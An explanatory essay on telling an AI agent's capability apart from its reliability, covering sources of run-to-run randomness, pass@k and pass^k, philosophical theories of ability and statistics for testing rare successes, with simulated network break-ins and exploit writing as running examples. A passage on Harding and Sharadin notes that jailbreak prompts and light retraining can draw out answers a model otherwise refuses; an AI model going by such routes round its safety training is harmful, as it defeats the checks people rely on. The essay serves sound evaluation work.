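# Capability and Reliability in Judging the Risks of AI Systems

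## What capability, reliability and randomness mean for an AI system

AI systems often give different results when run twice on the same task, so anyone judging them needs to distinguish capability from reliability. Capability is what a system can achieve under suitable conditions, even if it does not do so every time. Reliability is how dependably it behaves as required across repeated runs and changed conditions, including how severe its failures are.

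Suppose a tester connects an AI system to a copy of a company's network and tells it to get from an ordinary employee's laptop to the server that holds the customer records. (The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs similar tests on simulated networks.) The tester does this ten times, restoring the network to its original state before each attempt. Three attempts reach the server, and the other seven stall along the way.

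A defender who reads that result has good reason to worry, because an attacker needs to get in only once and can restart the system after a failure, often for little more than the price of the computing time. Suppose a manager finds the same three successes in ten in a system meant to pay the company's invoices. Seven batches out of ten leave suppliers unpaid or paid twice, and someone has to check all ten to find the three good ones, which no employer would accept. The defender and the manager both read the figure correctly, but their situations differ in the consequences of a failure and in who can try again.

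### Models, agents and runs

Such a system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. On its own, this only produces more text. To turn the model into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is software that supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a command line. The scaffold carries out the actions specified in the generated text and adds the results to the text for the next round.

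An agent's scaffold can matter as much as its model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. In its results, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of 500 programming tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

A run, or attempt, is one complete try at a task from a fresh start. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 office workflows (refunds, insurance claims, staff IT requests). Its software resets the database and opens a separate set of tools before every attempt, because leftovers from one attempt would distort the result of the next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes a run's transcript, the record of everything that happened in it, from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. For example, a transcript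 may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Li and colleagues found many failed runs that ended cleanly after a series of valid actions, so a clean ending is poor evidence of success.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation between runs is there by design. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents differ from run to run, describes a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. The model gives each a raw score: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, T, and gives each token a probability proportional to exp(score/T). It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

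| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, more than a third of runs don't begin by looking up the order. A different token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. That action brings back a different result, which becomes part of the text that shapes the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same programming task token by token and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the text and develop into different approaches to the problem.

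Setting the temperature to zero should remove this kind of randomness in theory, because the software then always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. In practice, the same input often still gives different outputs, partly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

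*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the order differs between two identical requests mainly because they are processed in batches of different sizes. A server handles many users' requests together, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the low-level routines arrange their sums differently for different batch sizes. The last decimal places of one user's result therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and when two tokens are almost tied, those decimal places determine which one ranks higher. A common explanation is instead that graphics processors split the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. The article argues that this is not the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same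 processor with the same data, gives the same answer to the last bit.

He's test ran one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times on a large open model at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the routines were rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts matched. Providers have an obvious reason to leave the variation in, because the fix slows the system. A trial workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *CoRun* (2026), which proposes a method with less overhead, reports that routines of this type reduced a server's throughput by up to 74%.

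Near-ties between candidate tokens can change scores as well as wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. When the team did the same arithmetic in 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the spread disappeared. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines disputes that explanation, but the measurements fit either account. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes answers that diverge even when requests arrive one at a time, because a server that reuses stored work from an earlier request computes fewer tokens in one pass, which also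 rearranges the sums.

The environment outside the model also varies. Web pages change, databases fill up, and connections time out. On a live network, people log in and services restart. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random-number generator prevents none of this. For agents, all these sources of randomness act together, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured their combined effect. At temperature zero, one agent's scores on the same 500 tasks ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten passes. Temperature zero did not narrow the spread in any of their set-ups.

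### Random is not the same as unreliable

Making a system deterministic does not necessarily make it reliable. Determinism only means that the same input gives the same output, and that output can be wrong every time. A random system can take a different route on each run and still reach the right result in nearly all of them. The checks that Li and colleagues use look only at the final state of the database, not at the route the system took.

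Removing randomness can lower a system's success rate. An agent built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at temperature zero, though Devstral-2 showed no clear difference. Removing randomness also doesn't make a system reliable. If the system that reached the server in three runs of ten were fully deterministic, it would get the same outcome every time on that exact network with those exact instructions, quite possibly a failure. But renaming a file or rewording a sentence may change the outcome, so results would vary between slightly different inputs instead of between runs.

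Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts: consistency across runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm failures do. They measure the consistency of outcomes on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, the minimum, and the three-in-ten attacker scores 0.16. Systems that always succeed and systems that always fail both score 1. They designed the measure to separate consistency from skill, so readers also need the success rate to interpret a consistency score.

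### Success rates over several runs

The success rate, p, is the probability that a single run of a given task succeeds. Three successes in ten runs suggest a p of about 0.3, but ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. The success rate determines pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

If the runs are independent, so that the result of one makes no difference to the chances of the next, the arithmetic is short. One run fails with probability 1 − p. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

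pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All k runs succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate (p) | At least one success in 10 runs (pass@10) | Ten successes in 10 runs (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 0.99 | nearly 100% | 90% |

Pass@k measures whether a system can ever do a task, which is the defender's concern, and pass^k measures whether it can be counted on to do it, which is the manager's. To the defender, a system with a success rate of 0.3 is hardly different from one with a rate of 0.9. Even 0.9 is poor for the manager, because a series of ten jobs will include at least one failure about two times in three. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats pass@3 as the sign of capability and pass^3 as the sign of reliability, and its pass^3 scores are between a third and a half of its pass@3 scores.

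Neither pass@k nor pass^k means much unless k is given. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% if the system has any chance of succeeding on a run, and pass^k approaches zero if it has any chance of failing. A system that succeeds on average once in a thousand runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand runs. It is less clear whether such rare success shows a capability at all, and philosophers who write about ability disagree about similar cases.

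The formulas also apply to only one task at a time. Benchmarks report averages over many tasks, and putting an average into the formulas gives badly wrong answers. DeepSWE-preview, in the second of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, solved 34.4% of tasks per run. If every task had that same success rate, five runs would solve 88% of them at least once and 0.5% of them every time. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The system solved some tasks on nearly every run and others on almost none, so retrying added fewer solved tasks than the formulas predict, and requiring success on every run eliminated fewer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) bases its method on separating variation across runs from differences across tasks.

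Average success rates also hide differences between systems. Over 20 runs per task, Li and colleagues measured an average success rate of 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.4% for the open-weight model Kimi-K3. The gap was wider for tasks completed on all 20 runs, at 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% on all 20 runs. That would be good enough for an attacker who can retry many times, but a business handling refunds would be far better served by Claude Opus 5.

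An unstable environment widens the gap between pass@3 and pass^3. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tool calls fail at random, raising the probability of failure in steps from zero to 60%. Pass@3 hardly changed, while pass^3 dropped sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model tested, the gap grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. The tasks were ordinary ones rather than attacks, but if the pattern also holds for attacks, an unreliable network would do little to stop an attacker who can retry.

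### From success rates to risk

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them, so a success rate alone doesn't measure it. Rabanser and colleagues, following a formulation that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981, multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, on a scale where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks then gets the same score as one that commits a grave violation in 1%, though few people would be indifferent between the two. Averaging safety with the other parts of reliability would hide even more, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall score.

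El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish risk assessment from evaluation. Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, estimating their severity and likelihood, and deciding which are acceptable. Evaluation means testing how often failures occur in practice and under which conditions. The tester's three successes in ten are an evaluation result. They help in estimating the likelihood of a break-in, which also depends on whether anyone hostile has access to the system, how many attempts the defenders would let pass before they noticed, and how closely the copied network resembles the real one. Severity depends on what is on the server, so a hospital would face a much greater risk than a bakery even if the same system were equally likely to break into both.

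## Deciding whether occasional success shows a capability

Estimating the likelihood of a break-in from three successful runs in ten assumes that those three runs show something about the system. A sceptic can reject that assumption. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody concludes that it can tell the time. If a system reaches the customer records on one run and gets lost on the next, with the same instructions and the same network, the success may have been luck, from a process whose results vary widely. On this view, an ability is something a system can use when needed, so a system that can't repeat its success hasn't shown one.

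In *AGI & LLM Reasoning*, the GDELT Project argues from a small experiment that one impressive output does not show a capability. The project, which monitors news media worldwide, gave a language model a screenshot from a Russian television discussion of the Nord Stream pipeline sabotage. In the first run, the model described "Bolshaya igra" as a Russian theory of long struggle with the West and used that theory to interpret the discussion. A researcher took this output for a glimmer of human-level intelligence. In the second run, the model described the phrase as the name of an organisation with a website, and in the third it correctly identified the phrase as the title of the talk show, "The Big Game". The project therefore proposes running each prompt three to five times in fresh sessions and crediting the model with a capability only if most runs succeed. For benchmarks, it would count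 even one wrong answer in five runs as a failure.

Repeated runs did expose the problem here, but the impressive first answer was wrong, and anyone who knew the programme could have rejected it without a second run. The example supports checking answers more than it supports ignoring rare successes. The proposed rule would also mislead a defender. A system that breaks in on 30% of its runs would succeed three or more times out of five only 16% of the time, so it would usually be judged incapable under the rule, although it would almost certainly break in at least once in ten attempts.

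The stopped clock in the proverb always gives the same reading, which has no connection with the hour. In *Are LLMs 'useful'?*, the pseudonymous blogger Azhdarchid imagines some clocks whose readings do vary. One is right half the time and otherwise shows 5:04, so its owner can keep looking until it shows something else. Another is right half the time and otherwise shows a random hour, so its owner can take ten or twenty readings and trust the ones that agree. The last clock belongs to a malicious demon. It is right about 80% of the time, but its errors are plausible and follow no pattern the owner could learn. Azhdarchid judges this clock useless, even though it is right more often than the other two.

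These clocks differ in whether the owner can recognise a wrong reading. Users of language models sometimes can't recognise a wrong answer, and the demon's clock is then a fair comparison. A break-in is different because it is clear whether the customer records have appeared on the screen. *Broken Clocks and Generative Models*, an article from the technology company Galois, adds that a broken clock works almost perfectly as a paperweight, so whether to trust a tool depends on the job.

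### What philosophers require of an ability

Anthony Kenny published a standard philosophical example of lucky success in the 1970s. A hopeless darts player hits the bull's-eye once in his life and can't do it again. Kenny denied that the player has the ability to hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Kenny was arguing against the theory that ability is a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so on that theory a single bull's-eye would prove that the player has the ability.

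Kenny's other example is more relevant to interpreting a success rate. Someone with a face-down pack of cards can pick a card that is either red or black, but can't pick a red one on request. Half of all attempts to pick a red card will still succeed, because half the pack is red. A 50% success rate can therefore be due entirely to chance, while a 1% success rate on a harder task may be far higher than chance could explain.

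The logician Peter Geach took the opposite view, thinking it obvious that "what a man does he can do" (quoted in Jaster 2020, *Agents' Abilities*). Alfred Mele accommodates both positions by distinguishing two senses of "ability". Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had what he calls the simple ability to roll it, but not the intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. How much control it requires is still in dispute.

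Jaster's own theory, the success view, makes reliability part of the definition of ability. Someone has the ability to do a thing if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The definition covers possible situations as well as actual ones, so a single failure doesn't show that someone lacks an ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt can still putt. Testers of AI systems should be equally cautious about drawing conclusions from one failed run and from one lucky success.

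On this account, ability is a matter of degree because it depends on a proportion. Jaster imagines two weather forecasters, Fred and Ted. Fred's method gives the right forecast for 99% of weather patterns, while Ted's fails for 45% of them. A theory based only on whether a correct forecast is possible doesn't distinguish between them. What counts as a "sufficiently high" proportion depends on the context. A poor driver can truthfully say that she can drive when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and that she can't when the car has to cross a crowded city.

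The demand for reliability and the idea that ability comes in degrees are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Both leave open how much reliability is enough, which depends on why someone is asking. The defender and the manager from the opening example can agree on every fact about a system that succeeds three times in ten and still disagree about whether it "can" do its task.

Jaster also grades abilities by the quality of the performance, which matters more in some activities than in others. People judge an archer almost entirely by how often she hits the target, but a pianist mostly by how well she plays. Counting successful break-ins measures only how often an attacker succeeds, so a silent intrusion counts the same as one that sets off every alarm, though the second is much less useful to an attacker.

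### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this debate to language models. They start with a deliberately naive procedure and then fix its flaws. In the naive version, a tester asks a model one question under one set of conditions and credits it with a capability if the answer is right.

Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary model called UNIFORM to explain why one success isn't enough to show a capability. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely, so it might write anything a language model can write. If one success were enough, UNIFORM would be capable of everything. They conclude that a capability requires more or less reliable success across a range of questions.

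The UNIFORM example is a stronger form of the stopped-clock objection because UNIFORM picks each token at random, with equal probability. But it only shows that barely possible successes aren't evidence of a capability, and those are far rarer than one in a hundred. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular ten-token command once in 10^50 attempts, so a model that produces it once in a hundred runs isn't picking tokens uniformly at random.

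Harding and Sharadin let the threshold of reliability vary with the capability. In a footnote they remark that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which the model does it may be a cause for concern. This is Jaster's point about context, applied to harm. Test results alone therefore can't settle where the threshold belongs, because someone has to judge how much harm a single success would do.

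For their next repair, Harding and Sharadin separate competence from performance, a distinction they take from Noam Chomsky's work on language. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes when the room is badly lit or something distracts him, but he is still competent. A model's performance also changes with its circumstances. Its scores can rise if the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, or if the software picks tokens differently. "Jailbreak" prompts draw out answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give. According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers therefore assume, usually without saying so, that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of background conditions.

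They think this is still too generous, because reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the label on every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the correct answer without doing any addition.

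Real cases are similar. The language model BERT scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts gave the wrong answer. In another study, researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs. Harding and Sharadin compare this requirement with the view, held by Ernest Sosa and others, that a success shows competence only if sensitivity to the right considerations explains it.

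Their final definition adds a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across questions whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. They call aiming at X "trying" for convenience and make no claim that models have intentions. To test for trying, they change the input and watch the output. If a model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and rewording the question as "what is the sum of" should not. The model that was told to output 57 fails this test because it also gives 57 for the new numbers, and a stopped clock fails for the same reason.

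A tester writes many questions, tests the model on them under several sets of conditions, and discards the outputs that don't count as attempts. If the remaining outputs succeed reliably under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability. Discarding outputs can change the result a great deal. If a model refuses to write an attack in 90 of 100 runs and writes a working attack in eight of the other ten, discarding the refusals raises its success rate from 8% to 80%.

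Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain safety training. In their view, training on human ratings mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks but leaves the capability intact, so a little further training, or the right prompt, can get the model to do those tasks again. A perfect content filter would also leave the model's general capability intact, though the filtered product would lack it. They recommend reporting both how often a model tries a task and how well it does when it tries, and they warn that the evidence is weaker when the model makes few attempts.

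An old objection to conditional theories applies here. Keith Lehrer described someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but can't bring himself to choose to. Similarly, if training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to write hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that the case is a problem, call it hypothetical for now, and point to a possible amendment.

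Randomness is a more immediate problem for their test, which requires the output to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A model that samples its tokens may give different outputs to the same question, so a tester has to run each version many times and compare success rates. If the model tries on every run and succeeds on one in a hundred, then under the definition it lacks the capability in those conditions, unless the harm is so serious that a very low threshold applies.

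### What a user can do with the model

People may be able to do things with a model that the model can't do itself. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model, and note that the second may be true when the first is false. They leave the relation between the two claims for separate work, but Jaster's definition helps explain it.

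Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of independent runs, and a user has software that restarts it automatically and a verifier that recognises a success. The user has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 runs, and a 99% chance in 459. By Jaster's standard the user has a reliable ability, because they succeed in nearly all the situations in which they set out to, while a single run of the model falls far short of that standard.

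Kenny's card player can gain an ability in the same way. If he can look at each card he draws, put it back if it is black, and draw again, he will find a red card within ten draws 99.9% of the time. Strictly, he has gained the ability to find a red card within ten draws, and is no better at finding one in a single draw. Claims about AI systems need the same precision, so anyone who reports that a user can break into a network with a model should give the number of runs.

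The user's ability depends on several conditions:

- The runs have to be independent enough for retrying to help. A model that always makes the same mistake on a task will still be making it on run 300.
- Failures mustn't end the attempt. If the defenders shut the attacker out after five tries, a 1% success rate gives less than a 5% chance of getting in.
- The verifier has to be accurate. If it wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred, then 100 runs will yield on average one real success and one false one, and the user won't know which is which.

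What the retries cost also matters, and it matters most when estimating an attacker's power.

When checking a result takes far less skill than producing it, as with a break-in, a user can turn occasional success into dependable success by retrying until an attempt works. Retrying doesn't help with a stopped clock, because recognising when it is right takes a working clock, and anyone who has one doesn't need the stopped one.

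Whether the resulting ability belongs to the user or to the model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the mathematical function that scores possible next tokens. They count the random choice of tokens and the scaffold as background conditions, but they also suggest treating a sufficiently complex scaffold as part of a new model. A retry loop with a verifier could be classified either way. For judging risk, it is safer to ask what a particular user could do with the whole set-up, since the answer doesn't depend on what counts as part of the model.

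### Random procedures that work dependably

Computer scientists rely on random procedures for work that has to succeed. A common type of encryption key requires prime numbers about 300 digits long. The simplest way to find one is to draw random odd numbers of that length and test each until one is prime. Only about one in 355 of these numbers is prime, so a single draw is less likely to succeed than a run of the 1% model. But after 3,000 draws, the chance of having found no prime is about 0.02%.

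The usual test for primes, Miller–Rabin, is also randomized. Each round passes a non-prime with a probability of at most one in four, so the probability that a non-prime passes forty independent rounds is below one in 10^24.

Security researchers and attackers also use random search, in a technique called fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash, because a crash often points to a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Almost none of the inputs turn up anything, but the method works because a computer can try each one with very little time or effort and detect crashes automatically.

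These examples show that a random system can have a capability, but not that every random system has one. A random-number generator can't find primes by itself. The generator, the test and the loop can find them together, but only because primes are common enough. In the same loop, UNIFORM would still need around 10^50 attempts to write one particular command. A language model succeeds often enough to bring the search within a user's budget. The comparison with primes is also imperfect because mathematicians know in advance how common primes are and each draw is independent of the last, while a tester has to estimate a model's success rate and can't assume that its attempts are independent.

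### Where researchers put the threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's accuracy from its capability. Accuracy is the model's average success rate in a single attempt, while capability is whether a correct answer lies within the range of outputs it produces. Because random sampling gives every possible text some probability, they count a question as within a model's capability only if its success rate on that question exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.001.

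Training that makes a system more dependable overall can remove some of its rare successes, so accuracy and capability don't always rise together. In one study, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised a small model's accuracy. But among the test problems that the model had previously solved in only one to four of 256 attempts, about a sixth dropped to no successes after training.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They treat a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below about 0.023, and as capable if the rate is at least 0.125, with a transitional zone in between. The upper threshold is meant to exclude "lucky guesses". A model that succeeds one time in a hundred is incapable under this standard but not under the looser one.

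| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Geach | One success | Capable |
| Kim and colleagues | A rate above a threshold of 0.001 to 0.01 | Capable or borderline |
| Wang and colleagues | A rate of at least 0.125 | Incapable, since 1% is below 0.023 |
| GDELT Project | Success in most of three to five runs | Almost always incapable |

The numbers in the third row depend on assumptions about how many runs someone can make. The upper threshold, 0.125, is one success in eight runs, and 0.023 is roughly the highest success rate that remains plausible after 128 runs without a success. For an attacker who can make 100 runs, the same reasoning would lower the upper threshold to 0.01, and the same model would count as capable. Thresholds like these are useful for comparing models over a fixed number of runs, but they don't mark a natural boundary between luck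 and ability.

Wang and colleagues also show why a model can rarely complete a long task and still have considerable skill at its individual steps. If a task has five independent steps and a model completes each one 40% of the time, it will complete all five about 1% of the time. If the rate for each step rises to 70%, it will complete all five about 17% of the time. In their experiments, models trained only on single steps of an invented algebra improved on problems with several steps. The steps of a real attack depend on each other, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to look at how far the 99 failed runs got.

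### Testing a one-in-a-hundred success

Suppose a tester gives a model the source code of a file-sharing program 100 times, and one run produces a working attack. The security researcher Sean Heelan ran a similar test with Linux code in 2025. Whether the single success shows a capability depends on a few checks.

The first step is to compare the model's success rate with that of random guessing. If the model had to name the faulty function in a program with 100 functions and succeeded once in a hundred attempts, it did no better than chance, and the result is no evidence of capability. If it had to write an attack that makes the program carry out a command of the tester's choice, random guessing would almost certainly fail. Comparing the model with a fuzzer given the same computing time is then more informative, because it shows whether the model adds anything to a tool that attackers already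 have.

The tester should then repeat the experiment with far more than three to five runs. If the true success rate is 1%, five new runs will contain no success 95% of the time, so their failure would tell the tester almost nothing. Three hundred new runs would contain at least one success with 95% probability. If all 300 fail, the original success was probably a rarer event than it looked, or something about the first set of runs was different. (How precisely a given number of runs pins down the rate is a question of confidence intervals.)

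The next step is to rule out memorisation. If the flaw was public before the model's training ended, the successful run may have reproduced a published attack. The tester can write a new program with a comparable flaw, or apply Harding and Sharadin's test to the old one. Renaming the variables should leave the success rate roughly unchanged, and repairing the flaw should stop the model from reporting it. If the model still reports the flaw after the repair, its report doesn't depend on the code. At a success rate of 1%, each version needs several hundred runs.

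A memorised attack may still be dangerous. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that sells only vases he has seen before. An attacker can likewise use a memorised attack on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. The success then supports the narrower claim that the AI system can exploit known flaws in unpatched software.

It also matters who selected the successful run and what they selected it from. The GDELT Project complains that some celebrated results are the only good output from a long series of poor ones. Such a result is misleading if the person reporting it omits the other runs, and harmless if they give the total. But a tester who already knew where the flaw was could spot the right answer at once, whereas a user without that knowledge would have to investigate all 100 confident reports. Unless the set-up includes an automatic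 check, such as running the attack against a copy of the program, the success partly reflects the tester's ability. One success in 100 runs of a single task also differs from one success across 100 different tasks, because in the second case the model might solve that one task every time.

If the result survives all this, the tester can report it along with the model and scaffold, the token budget, the program under attack, the verifier and the number of runs. The tester could then claim that under these conditions the model produces a working attack in roughly one run in a hundred, so a user who can make several hundred runs and check them automatically can expect to get one. This doesn't show that the model would succeed on another program, or on a live network where each failure might alert the defenders.

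## Measuring how often a system succeeds

If one of a hundred runs produces a working attack, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from roughly one in 4,000 to one in 18. Rates in this range fit the result reasonably well, but an attacker's prospects differ enormously across it. More runs narrow the range. But decisions the tester makes before the first run can change the result more than chance does, so the procedure starts with those decisions.

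### Setting up the test

The tester first defines success as a state of the world that a verifier can check, such as a copy of the customer records outside the network. A clean ending is not enough to show success, since 85% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues re-examined ended cleanly. In 67% of these runs, the agent had also changed some record and received no error from its last tool call, so a tester who relied on those signs would have counted these failures as successes.

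The definition must also specify in advance how to count cases such as a run that times out or reaches the goal by breaking the rules. Li and colleagues count a run lost to a server error as a failure. That suits a business, because a missing refund matters to the customer whatever the cause, but it understates what the model can do.

Next, the tester fixes the model version, the scaffold, the temperature and the token budget, because a success rate applies only to that combination. Devstral-2's score fell by almost half when only the scaffold changed. If the tester improves the prompt after seeing the first results, the later runs measure a different system, and pooling them with the earlier ones gives a rate that describes neither system. It is safer to tune the set-up on one group of tasks and measure on another.

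The tester then runs every task the same number of times, starting fresh each time, and chooses which sources of variation to allow. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a second language model simulates the customer and its wording varies slightly between runs, so 20 runs of one task also test whether the agent can handle different phrasing. On a simulated network, the tester similarly chooses whether other users log in and services restart during the attack.

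Finally, the tester reports the number of successes for each task, c out of n runs, and gives the uncertainty of every rate. Reporting only an average would lose these counts, which readers can use to calculate the average itself, pass@k and pass^k.

### What ten runs can establish

The tester from the opening example saw three successes in ten. The exact 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest success rate that wouldn't make this result too surprising. If the true rate were 6.7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, so 6.7% is the lower limit. If it were 65%, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, which gives the upper limit. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments.

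| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |

Ten runs per model are too few to show that a newer model with six successes is more capable than an older one with three, even though its observed success rate is twice as high. Tests on cyber ranges have produced both counts. The confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlap alone doesn't prove that the models are equal, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) doesn't show a clear difference either. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons. With 100 runs each, the same rates would be clearly different.

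A wide interval can still be enough for a decision. At the lower limit of 6.7%, an attacker with ten independent runs has a 50% chance of at least one success, and at the upper limit success is practically certain, so a defender has reason to act wherever the true rate lies in that range. Even at the upper limit, the manager has only a 1.4% chance of getting ten correct payment batches in a row. Ten runs are therefore enough to reject this model for paying invoices, though too few to rank two models.

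### When no run succeeds

If all ten runs fail, the observed success rate, p, is zero, and so is the usual approximation of its standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Taken literally, a standard error of zero would mean certainty that the system can't do the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, published in November 2026 by two Microsoft researchers, warns against this reading because a run of failures doesn't establish that the true probability of success is zero.

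The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true success rate is p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred failures in a row therefore rule out success rates above about 3%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. For ten runs the approximation gives 30%, a little above the exact figure of 26%. By the same rule, if a payment system handles 100 batches without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

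The derivation also shows that n failed runs give little reassurance when an attacker can make as many runs as the tester did. If the success rate is at the upper limit, n runs all fail 5% of the time, so at least one succeeds 95% of the time. A tester who sees only failures in n runs therefore hasn't excluded a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in n runs. To rule out a chance above 10%, the tester would need about 28 times as many failed runs as the attacker can make. This assumes that the test runs are independent and that the attacker has the same model, scaffold and budget as the tester.

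### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The formulas 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k use the true success rate p, but the tester knows only that c of n runs succeeded. Substituting c/n for p gives a biased estimate, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the true value.

The bias appears even with two runs. If p is 0.5, the true pass^2 is 0.25. Two runs produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Substituting c/n for p gives estimates, (c/n)², of 0, 0.25 and 1 for these outcomes. Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average 0.375, which is 50% higher than the true value.

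The unbiased estimators avoid this by counting groups of runs. For pass@k, the tester considers every possible way of choosing k of the n runs and finds the share of those groups with at least one success. For pass^k, the tester finds the share in which every run succeeded. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

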